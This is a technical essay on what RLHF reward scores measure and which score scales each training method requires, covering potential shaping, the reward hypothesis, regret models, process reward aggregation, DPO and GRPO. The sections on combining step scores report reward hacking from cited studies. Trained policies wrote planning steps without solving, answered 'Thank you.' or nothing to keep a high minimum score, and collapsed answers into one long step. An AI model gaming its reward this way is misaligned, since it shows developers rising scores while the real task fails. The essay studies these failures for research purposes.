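The usual training data don't determine this zero. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that judges normally compare segments of equal length, so a constant added to every step raises both totals by the same amount and cancels. Suppose the true reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches a goal. A learned reward of +1 per step would fit judgements of equal-length segments just as well, but the best policy under it would be to avoid the goal for ever. Researchers often make every run the same length, which makes the constant harmless. Judges could instead compare segments of different lengths, which is what determines the constant in Skalse and colleagues' analysis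 of fragment comparisons.

### Moving reward between steps

*Potential shaping* changes the rewards for individual steps without changing which policies are best. We give each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add the rise in potential to the reward for each step:

new reward = old reward + Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation).

With discounting, we multiply the potential of the next situation by the discount factor. The potential at the end of the task is 0.

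Suppose a van can reach a customer by two routes, and every step has a penalty of 1. We set the potentials to 1 for the depot, 5 for the bridge, 3 for the park, 4 for the square and 0 for the customer.

| Route | Original rewards | Total | Shaped rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, bridge, customer | −1, −1 | −2 | 3, −6 | −3 |
| Depot, park, square, customer | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | 1, 0, −5 | −4 |

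The potential of every place along the way is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only the depot's potential remains, which lowers both totals by 1. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping leaves the best policies unchanged for any choice of potentials.

If every run has the same length, adding 1 to the score at each step is also potential-based shaping, because we can set the potential to minus the number of steps left. If runs differ in length, a situation may not have a definite number of steps left, and adding the constant can change the best policy.

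Comparisons of complete runs therefore don't determine the rewards for single steps. The two steps on the bridge route have equal original rewards, but the first step's shaped reward is 9 higher than the second's. A judge who sees only complete deliveries provides no evidence about which set of rewards is right.

The same cancellation lets a model that scores whole texts also score individual steps. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) scores a reasoning step as the reward score at its end minus the score at the end of the previous step. These differences don't depend on the prompt's zero point, and they add up to the total change in score from start to finish.

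### When a sum can represent preferences

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which preferences satisfy it. The paper considers preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories.

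Their first four conditions are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. These give each history a utility on an interval scale. We could then define the reward for a step as the change in utility when we add that step to the history so far. These rewards add up to the right total only because we defined them that way, and the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it.

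A reward that depends only on the step itself requires a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. In its simplest form, without discounting, we toss a coin between two histories g and h and put an extra step t in front of one of them. The judge must not care which one gets the extra step. If u is utility, this means that

u(t, then g) − u(g) = u(t, then h) − u(h),

so the step contributes the same amount whatever follows it. The general form allows the step to reduce the importance of what follows:

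u(t, then g) − u(t, then h) = γ(t) × (u(g) − u(h)),

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus γ times the utility of the rest. The empty history has a utility of 0, and the rewards are unique up to multiplication by a positive constant, so they form a ratio scale. In theory, preferences can therefore fix the zero point, which judgements of equal-length segments do not determine.

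An answer ruined by its last step may or may not meet the fifth condition. Suppose a medical answer calculates a dose from the patient's weight, and its final line gives either the right dose or ten times the right dose. On its own, the right line has a utility of 3 and the wrong line has a utility of −5. If the calculation before it adds 2 in both cases, the complete answers have utilities of 5 and −3, and a sum represents the judge's preferences.

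But many judges would say that correct working is worth nothing if the answer ends with a dangerous dose. The complete answers then have utilities of 5 and −5. Putting the working before the right line gives the coin toss an average utility of (5 − 5)/2 = 0, while putting it before the wrong line gives (3 − 5)/2 = −1. The judge prefers the first, so an undiscounted sum can't represent the judge's preferences. Discounting can't fix this, because γ would have to be 10/8 = 1.25, above the limit of 1.

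A harder case is one where an early step determines which last step is right. Suppose the right dose is 5 milligrams, and an answer begins by saying whether doses are in milligrams or micrograms, then ends with "5" or "5,000". The better ending is "5" if the answer began with milligrams and "5,000" if it began with micrograms. The difference in utility between the endings changes sign depending on the opening, so no positive γ fits. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), in which an agent has to take different actions in two situations but may choose which action to take in each.

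The remedy is to let the reward for a step depend on what came before. A reward model for reasoning can do this because it takes the question and all the earlier steps as input when it scores the next one. Its scores can then add up to the judge's utility for the whole answer. But the score for the line "5" describes that line only in that answer, unlike the length of a rod, which stays the same wherever we put it.

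Some preferences fail the earlier conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the reward hypothesis excludes goals without a common measure, such as those of the judge who ranks neither the blunt nor the gentle answer above the other but doesn't consider them equal. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a limit can violate both independence and continuity. A taxi company that wants the fastest service possible without exceeding a certain average accident rate may therefore have a goal that no sum of rewards can represent.

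### Whether judges add up rewards

Most work on learning rewards from segments assumes that people prefer the segment with the higher summed reward. Knox and colleagues doubted this and proposed that people judge by *regret*, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. If chance plays no part,

regret = best return available at the start − (rewards collected + best return available from the end).

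Suppose a van is five steps from its goal and every step has a reward of −1. Driving two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a summed reward of −2. But the best return available is −5 at the start, −3 after the approach and −7 after the retreat, so the regrets are 0 and 4. The usual logistic formula predicts that 98 per cent of judges will prefer the approach if they judge by regret, and that they will be evenly divided if they judge by summed reward.

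Both models use sums, but they differ on which numbers judges add. Regret with its sign reversed is the summed reward plus the increase in the best available return, which is potential shaping with the best return as the potential. When chance plays no part, the two models make the same predictions about complete runs from the same start, because nothing remains to be gained at the end.

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people recruited online to play a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. Moves used fuel, and players earned 50 dollars for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each player then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 judgements from 50 people.

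| Model of the judges | Average loss on held-out judgements |
|---|---|
| Always predicts 50 per cent | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

These losses correspond to giving the observed choices a typical probability of about 50, 54 and 57 per cent. Regret predicts better, but neither model predicts individual judgements well. More direct evidence that people look beyond summed reward comes from pairs with the same difference in summed reward, where players tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in the two groups large enough to test.

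With small training sets, rewards learned under the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the summed-reward model, even though the researchers had added a second batch of comparisons chosen to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the summed-reward model did worse than driving at random. With large training sets, both models did well. But the players could see the map and knew the goal, and the regret model is less plausible for a judge who can't tell what the best next step would have been.

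### Teaching judges to fit the model

Researchers can try to change how people judge instead of changing the model to fit their judgements. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They compared people's judgements with a control group's to see whether the judgements had moved towards the intended model.

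| Intervention | People per group | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the sum or regret of each segment | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | yes | yes |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | yes | no |
| Reword the question | 9 | yes | not significantly |

The control group answered the question "Which path do you prefer?" Other participants answered reworded versions about which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that lessons about regret did not carry over to a new game because calculating regret tired people out. The control group's judgements were also already close to regret, which left little room for improvement.

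Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the interventions as changing how people express their values, not the values themselves. This is reasonable for the game, because everyone had learned the same payoffs and the researchers could compare the learned rewards with those payoffs. In most cases, the rewards learned after an intervention led to good driving more often. People who had learned to add up rewards followed the model much more closely than the control group, but the rewards learned from their judgements did comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to limits on what can be learned from judgements of summed reward, and the missing zero is one such limit. A closer fit between judges and model is therefore not enough to show that the measurement has improved.

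Training people can also change what we measure. Buying a lottery ticket may be a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Someone who switches from judging outcomes to judging decisions gives different answers because they are answering a different question, even if their values stay the same. Teaching people to add payoffs correctly corrects a measurement error if we want to measure the payoffs, but it may suppress part of the answer if we want to know which segment people consider better overall.

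The danger is greater for medical answers, where nobody can give the judges a list of correct payoffs. If we teach judges to score each step and add the scores, their judgements will pass a test of additivity, but only because we taught them to add. A judge who thinks a dangerous last line makes the earlier steps worthless will no longer be able to say so. We could check whether the training helped by comparing the learned rewards with how untrained judges rate complete answers, or with what happens to people who follow the advice.

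### Sum, product or minimum

A *process reward model* scores each step in a chain of reasoning. To choose between complete solutions, engineers combine each solution's step scores into one number. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes the sum and the mean as typical choices, while *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) lists the product, the minimum and the score of the last step. Different rules can lead to different choices of solution from the same step scores.

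| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.9 twice | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Careful | 0.92 six times | 5.52 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Padded | 0.99 nine times, 0.4 once | 9.31 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The padded solution ranks highest by sum and by mean despite its doubtful step, the short one by product, and the careful one by minimum.

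The sum also depends on how we divide the text. Cutting a rod in two doesn't change its total length, but dividing a step that scores 0.9 may produce two steps that each score 0.9, which doubles its contribution to the sum. The product avoids this problem if each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier steps are. Dividing a step with a probability of 0.81 into two steps with probabilities of 0.9 then leaves the product unchanged, and the product is the probability that the whole solution is free of errors. We can also add the logarithms of these probabilities, where zero means that a step is certain to be correct. Step scores come closest to behaving like lengths in this form, but the probabilities must be accurate.

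Multiplying scores that are not probabilities makes little sense, since two bad steps that score −2 each would give a product of 4. Taking the minimum requires only an ordinal scale shared by all the steps, because any increasing renumbering of that scale leaves the lowest score lowest. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) accordingly uses the product for models that output probabilities and the minimum for models that output other real numbers.

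The product can also reward omissions, because removing a step removes a factor that is usually below 1. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) deleted a step from one solution, rescored it and replaced another candidate in a pool of 32 with the shortened version. The edit changed the selected solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean, which takes the nth root of the product of n scores and so removes the direct effect of length. This held in all 14 combinations of seven scoring models and two sets of mathematics problems, with an average difference of 9.6 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 11 of them.

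However, the choice of rule made little difference to accuracy. When Qwen, one of the scoring models, scored unedited solutions, both rules selected a correct answer to 447 of 500 easier problems. On 500 harder problems, the product was right 372 times and the geometric mean 369 times. The rules often selected different solutions, but in most of these cases the two solutions had the same final answer or were both right or both wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* likewise found almost no difference between the product and the score of the last step for most of the language models it tested.

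The rule for combining step scores matters more in training, because a policy can learn to write the kind of steps that the rule rewards. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared the sum with the minimum when training models to solve mathematics problems. With the sum, a step gets credit for its own score and all later scores. One nine-step response began with three planning steps that scored well, but the solution that followed had several errors. The sum gave the first step a credit of 2.54, so training made such openings more likely. A smoothed version of the minimum gave it a credit of −0.14.

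Training with the sum of the step scores collapsed after 25 updates, as the model learned to plan without solving anything. After 80 updates, its average on five mathematics tests was about 30 per cent, down from 39.5 before training. With the minimum step score instead of the sum, the best version reached 49.3 per cent, slightly above the 48.3 per cent from training on checked final answers. The collapse was partly due to where zero was set on the scale. Planning steps scored above 0, so writing more of them raised the total. Subtracting 1 from every step's score would make extra planning lower the total, but could then reward stopping too soon.

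Using the minimum step score also failed after about 270 updates, when the reward rose while accuracy fell sharply and the model wrote replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so a short harmless reply is a safe way to score well. Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem by also checking final answers for a tenth of the training problems, which raised the best average to 53.3 per cent. In another version, they subtracted average step scores in a way that penalised solutions with more steps, and the model learned to write everything as one very long step.

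Taking the mean removes the direct reward for length, which is why *SeekJudge* (2026) uses it for agents that operate computers. But a policy can still raise the mean by surrounding a bad step with easy ones. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* that training with the mean on medical questions pushed the reward close to its maximum while accuracy fell. Training with the minimum raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four sets of questions from 63.5 to 74.0 per cent. They argue that the minimum improves only when the weakest step does. A policy could also raise the minimum by leaving that step out, but they gave no reward to responses without a recognisable answer, which rules out replies like "Thank you."

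Taking the minimum step score suits a proof, where one false step can undo the conclusion. It suits a history lesson less well, because one wrong date would lower the score as much as ten equally bad ones.

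## What each training method requires of the scores

Reward scores can be partly arbitrary without harming training. Judges' choices usually fit several reward functions equally well, but as Skalse and colleagues point out, we need to know which one is right only if they lead to different results. To see what a training method requires, we can list the renumberings of the scores that leave the trained policy unchanged. The judges' choices are enough for the method if this list includes every renumbering that leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

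### Selecting responses

Best-of-n selection needs only the order of the scores among responses to the same prompt. We could renumber the medical answers as 3, 2 and 1 and the poems as 30, 20 and 1, and best-of-n would still return response A for both prompts. Training the policy to imitate the selected responses also needs only this order.

Filtering a pool of responses to many prompts requires a single order for the whole pool, not just an order within each prompt. Choices between responses to the same prompt don't provide this. In Lambert's example table, the five highest scores include no response to the fifth prompt, but if we add 0.25 to every score for that prompt, they include two. The sizes of the gaps between scores don't matter, because applying the same increasing function to every score would leave the order unchanged.

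A developer who trusts only the order of the scores within each prompt can still train a policy. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains the policy to write each response about as often as best-of-n selection would return it. The method uses a response's score only to find the probability that a random response from the reference model scores lower. If the reference model writes the three medical answers equally often, this probability is 2/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 0 for C, whatever the gaps between their scores. With n = 2, the policy should write A 56 per cent of the time, B 33 per cent and C 11 per cent.

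### The optimum of KL-regularised training

KL-regularised training maximises the average score minus β times the divergence from the reference model. For one prompt, the best policy is

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, we take logarithms and solve for the score:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

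When we substitute this for the score in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π_opt).

The first term is the same for every policy π. The divergence is 0 if π equals π_opt and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest at π_opt.

The table shows the best policy for the medical question if the reference model writes the three answers equally often and β is 1.

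| Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |
| Add 10 to every score | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |
| Double every score | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Double every score and double β | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |
| Raise only B's score, from 0.5 to 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.6% | 3.0% |

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies each e^(r/β) by the same number, which cancels on division by Z(x). The constant can therefore differ from prompt to prompt without changing the best policy, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proves. So it doesn't matter for this method that pairwise data leaves the zero points undetermined.

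The unit matters only in relation to β, because multiplying every score by a has the same effect as dividing β by a. An engineer who switches to a reward model whose score gaps are twice as large can recover the old policy by doubling β. Otherwise, the policy changes even if nobody's opinion of the answers has changed. For example, if more careful judges double every gap and β stays at 1, the share of A rises from 79 to 95 per cent.

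One β normally applies to all prompts, so scores on different prompts need a common unit. If we double only the poem scores, the policy moves further from the reference model on poems but does not change on medical questions.

Raising only B's score keeps the order but changes the best policy, and no choice of β can undo the change. In the original scores, the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, so with this reference model the best policy's odds of A against B equal its odds of B against C for every β. After the change, the gaps are 0.5 and 2.5, so the two odds are no longer equal for any β. KL-regularised training therefore needs scores with meaningful intervals.

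Intervals matter even when β is small, because they determine how rare a better answer can be under the reference model before the policy writes it less often than a worse one. With β = 0.1, the gap of 1.5 between A and B multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by e^15, or about 3.3 million, so the policy would write A almost every time unless A started out far less likely than B. A reference model can easily give one particular response a billionth of the probability of another. If A were that much less likely than B, the policy would still write B about 300 times as often as A.

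Training only approximates the target this formula describes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates it without training a policy. It draws a pool of responses from the reference model and weights each one by its exponential factor. This weighting depends on the gaps between scores, whereas best-of-n selection from the same pool depends only on their order.

### Scores inside the policy

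DPO (direct preference optimisation) uses the same formula in reverse. The equation for r(x, y) expresses a score in terms of the policy that is best for it, apart from the term β log Z(x), which is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only gaps, so this term cancels. We can therefore treat

β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

as the policy's implicit score for a response, and train the policy directly on the judges' choices with the usual reward model loss.

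In the first row of the table, the implicit scores of the medical answers are 0.86, −0.64 and −2.14. The gaps between them are still 1.5, but the zero point has moved. An implicit score of 0 means that the policy produces the response as often as the reference model does. Like the zero of centred scores, this zero doesn't mark a particular level of quality, because the policy can't make every response less likely than the reference model does.

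DPO receives no external scores, so its requirements apply to the judges. If the judges choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and the data covers enough pairs, the gaps between implicit scores approach the true log-odds, and the policy approaches the optimum of KL-regularised training. The size of the gaps also affects each training step. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO gives a pair more weight when the implicit scores rank it wrongly. The weight is proportional to 0.18 when the chosen response leads by 1.5 and to 0.82 when it trails by 1.5. Without these weights, the language model could degenerate.

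When each pair has only one judgement, the best-fitting gap is infinite for any β. The penalty in DPO therefore restrains the policy only to the extent that the data, or the network's tendency to give similar pairs similar gaps, keeps the gaps finite.

### Dividing by the group's spread

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation, and engineers call the result a response's *advantage*. Suppose two responses score 0.50 and 0.51. Their mean is 0.505 and their standard deviation is 0.005, so their advantages are −1 and 1. If they score 0 and 100, the mean and standard deviation are both 50, and the advantages are again −1 and 1. (Some versions calculate the standard deviation slightly differently, which gives −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases.)

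For Bradley–Terry scores, a gap of 0.01 means that 50.25 per cent of judges would prefer the higher-scoring response, while a gap of 100 means that practically everyone would. In a group of two responses, GRPO gives both gaps the same training signal. With three or more responses, it uses the relative sizes of the gaps within the group. The medical answers have advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If B scored 1.5, the advantages would be 0.89, 0.51 and −1.40, so training would start to encourage B.

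GRPO needs an interval scale for each prompt but no common unit across prompts. This helps if a reward model's unit varies between prompts, as it would if judges were much noisier about poems than about medicine. If the unit is the same everywhere, GRPO discards information about which differences are large, so a misplaced comma in an answer to one prompt can influence training as much as a fatal dose in an answer to another.

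Noise makes this worse, because the difference between 0.50 and 0.51 may be a random error of the reward model, and dividing by the spread makes it count as much as a large difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that this division sets a lower limit on the error in a prompt's update, inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. For the same amount of noise, reducing a group's spread to a tenth makes the limit a hundred times as high.

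The best-known criticism of dividing by the standard deviation comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper studied mathematics problems scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of 8 answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the division widens the gap between correct and wrong answers from 1 to 2. If 7 of 8 are correct, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the gap becomes about 3. The division therefore gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard for the model, which the paper calls a difficulty bias. The paper also found that GRPO penalises long wrong answers too little because of how it averages over the length of each response.

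Their remedy, "Dr. GRPO" (short for "GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions and keeps only the subtraction of the mean. In their experiments, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy did not fall. But they removed both divisions at once, and we would expect removing the division by length to shorten wrong answers on its own, so the experiments give little evidence about the effect of dividing by the spread.

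Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, isolate that effect for rewards of 0 and 1. If a share μ of a group's answers is correct, the total push towards correct answers has strength μ(1 − μ) before the division. This is the variance, σ², so dividing by the standard deviation σ leaves a strength of σ. The push is still strongest for an evenly split group. With 7 of 8 answers correct, it is 66 per cent as strong as for an even split under GRPO, and 44 per cent as strong under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, is therefore misleading when it says the formula pushes hardest on prompts that are almost decided. GRPO reduces the influence of those prompts, but by less than Dr. GRPO does.

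The division also changes the training objective. With large groups, Dr. GRPO increases the average probability p of solving a problem, while GRPO increases the average of 2 arcsin √p, which is steepest near 0 and 1. Raising one problem's success rate from 0 to 5 per cent increases its 2 arcsin √p by 0.45, while raising another's from 50 to 60 per cent increases it by only 0.20, even though the second improvement adds twice as many expected correct answers. Success rates come from counts and have a common unit across problems, so here the division discards a meaningful comparison.

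GRPO's division by the standard deviation may still be useful. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 problems, each with its own adjustable success rate. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO, which drops the division. Dropping it also makes every step smaller, which may explain part of the difference. In a real language model, unlike in the simulation, progress on one problem can help or harm progress on another. Bay and Yearick call the division "a modeling choice" and recommend basing it on whether the developer cares more about overall accuracy or about hard problems.

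Some other methods also subtract without dividing. Leave-one-out training, for example, takes each response's score and subtracts the mean score of the other responses in its group. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the result equals Dr. GRPO's advantage times a constant that depends only on group size. Under these methods, each prompt can have its own zero point, but all prompts must share a unit.

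### What clipping limits

Many RLHF systems use *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the policy. The limit applies to the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, usually word by word. With a limit of 20 per cent, once training has made a word in a good response 1.2 times as likely, making it more likely doesn't increase the training objective any further in that round. GRPO includes the same rule. Because the limit applies to probabilities, it doesn't depend on the scale used for the scores.

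Clipping the scores themselves, by contrast, requires a fixed unit and a fixed zero point. If we cap the medical scores at 1, they become 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and A's lead over B shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5. If we first add 10 to every score, the cap makes all three equal, leaving no differences to train on.

### Training on preference probabilities

Some methods, such as Nash learning from human feedback, use preference probabilities without turning them into scores. Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual target, a *von Neumann winner*, which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

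This target still makes sense when preferences form a cycle, with two thirds of judges preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A policy that writes each answer a third of the time wins exactly half of its comparisons against any opponent. The best-fitting reward scores for the three answers are equal, so KL-regularised training on them leaves the reference model unchanged. If that model writes A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each, a policy that always writes C beats it in about 62 per cent of comparisons.

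When one answer beats every other, as A does on the medical question, the von Neumann winner always writes that answer, whatever the size of the majorities. In a cycle, the size of each majority affects how often the policy should write each answer. These methods don't assume that a single score fits the judges, but they need reliable probabilities for many pairs.

### Training signals and measurements

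An engineer might object that reward scores were never meant to measure anything, and that a calculation on them needs no justification beyond leading to a better model. Engineers already choose learning rates this way, by trying several and keeping the one that trains the best model. Lambert observes that RLHF research mostly aims to maximise performance on particular skills, not to check how closely a model matches specific values.

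In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained language models to fix software, with a reward of 1 if the repaired program passed its tests and 0 if it failed. When every attempt at a task fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from GRPO. They therefore also had the model compare its own failed attempts, with a correct solution for reference, and used a Bradley–Terry model to turn these comparisons into scores. They standardised the scores within each task, set those near the mean to 0, compressed the rest and limited them to between −0.15 and 0.15, so that a failed attempt could never outscore a successful one.

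The resulting scores can't be assumed to measure debugging quality on an interval scale. On one standard test, a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 32.1 to 34.7 per cent, and random rewards of the same size did not produce this gain. The size of the gain is uncertain because the margins of error cover repeated tests of the trained models, not repeated training runs. But the claim that the procedure improves the success rate doesn't depend on what the scores mean, because the evidence for it is a count of repaired programs.

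The objection is therefore right about claims of this kind, but it doesn't extend to claims about what people value. Suppose training with GRPO improves a comma in each of nine poems and makes one medical answer recommend a fatal dose. If every judge notices each change, the new policy wins 90 per cent of comparisons with the old one. That win rate is accurate, but it doesn't show that people value the new policy's answers more, because it counts the fatal dose the same as a comma.

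Judging a training method only by its results still requires measurement, because someone has to decide what counts as a good result. For software, tests can do this. For poems and medical advice, developers often resort to win rates or another reward model's scores. If a developer judges the trained model by its mean reward score, the judgment depends on the same units and zero points that looking only at results was supposed to make irrelevant.

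Even an engineer who cares only about performance can use the theory to predict which settings will stop working after a change of reward model. For example, β needs adjusting if the unit changes, and a cap on raw scores needs adjusting if either the unit or the zero point changes. These predictions follow from the algebra of each method, whether or not the scores measure anything. In the table, a and b are the same for all prompts, while a_k and b_k may differ for each prompt k.

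| Method | Renumberings that leave the result unchanged | Weakest scale that is enough | Whether choices within prompts provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, or imitating its selections | any increasing function, chosen separately for each prompt | ordinal, separate for each prompt | yes, if preferences have a consistent order |
| Filtering a pool across prompts | any increasing function, the same for all prompts | ordinal, shared by all prompts | no |
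| KL-regularised training, β fixed | x → x + b_k | difference, with a zero point for each prompt | yes, under the Bradley–Terry model |
| KL-regularised training, β multiplied by a | x → ax + b_k | interval, with a common unit and a zero point for each prompt | yes, if the judges' noise follows one known rule |
| DPO | x → x + b_k, for the scores assumed to explain the choices | difference, with a zero point for each prompt | yes, under the Bradley–Terry model |
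| GRPO | x → a_k x + b_k | interval, separate for each prompt | yes, if the noise follows a known rule within each prompt |
| Dr. GRPO and leave-one-out, with the step size adjusted for a | x → ax + b_k | interval, with a common unit and a zero point for each prompt | yes, if the judges' noise follows one known rule |
| Capping raw scores | none that moves scores across the cap or changes gaps below it | absolute | no |
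| Von Neumann winner | no scores to renumber | probabilities estimated from counts | yes, with enough judgements of each pair |
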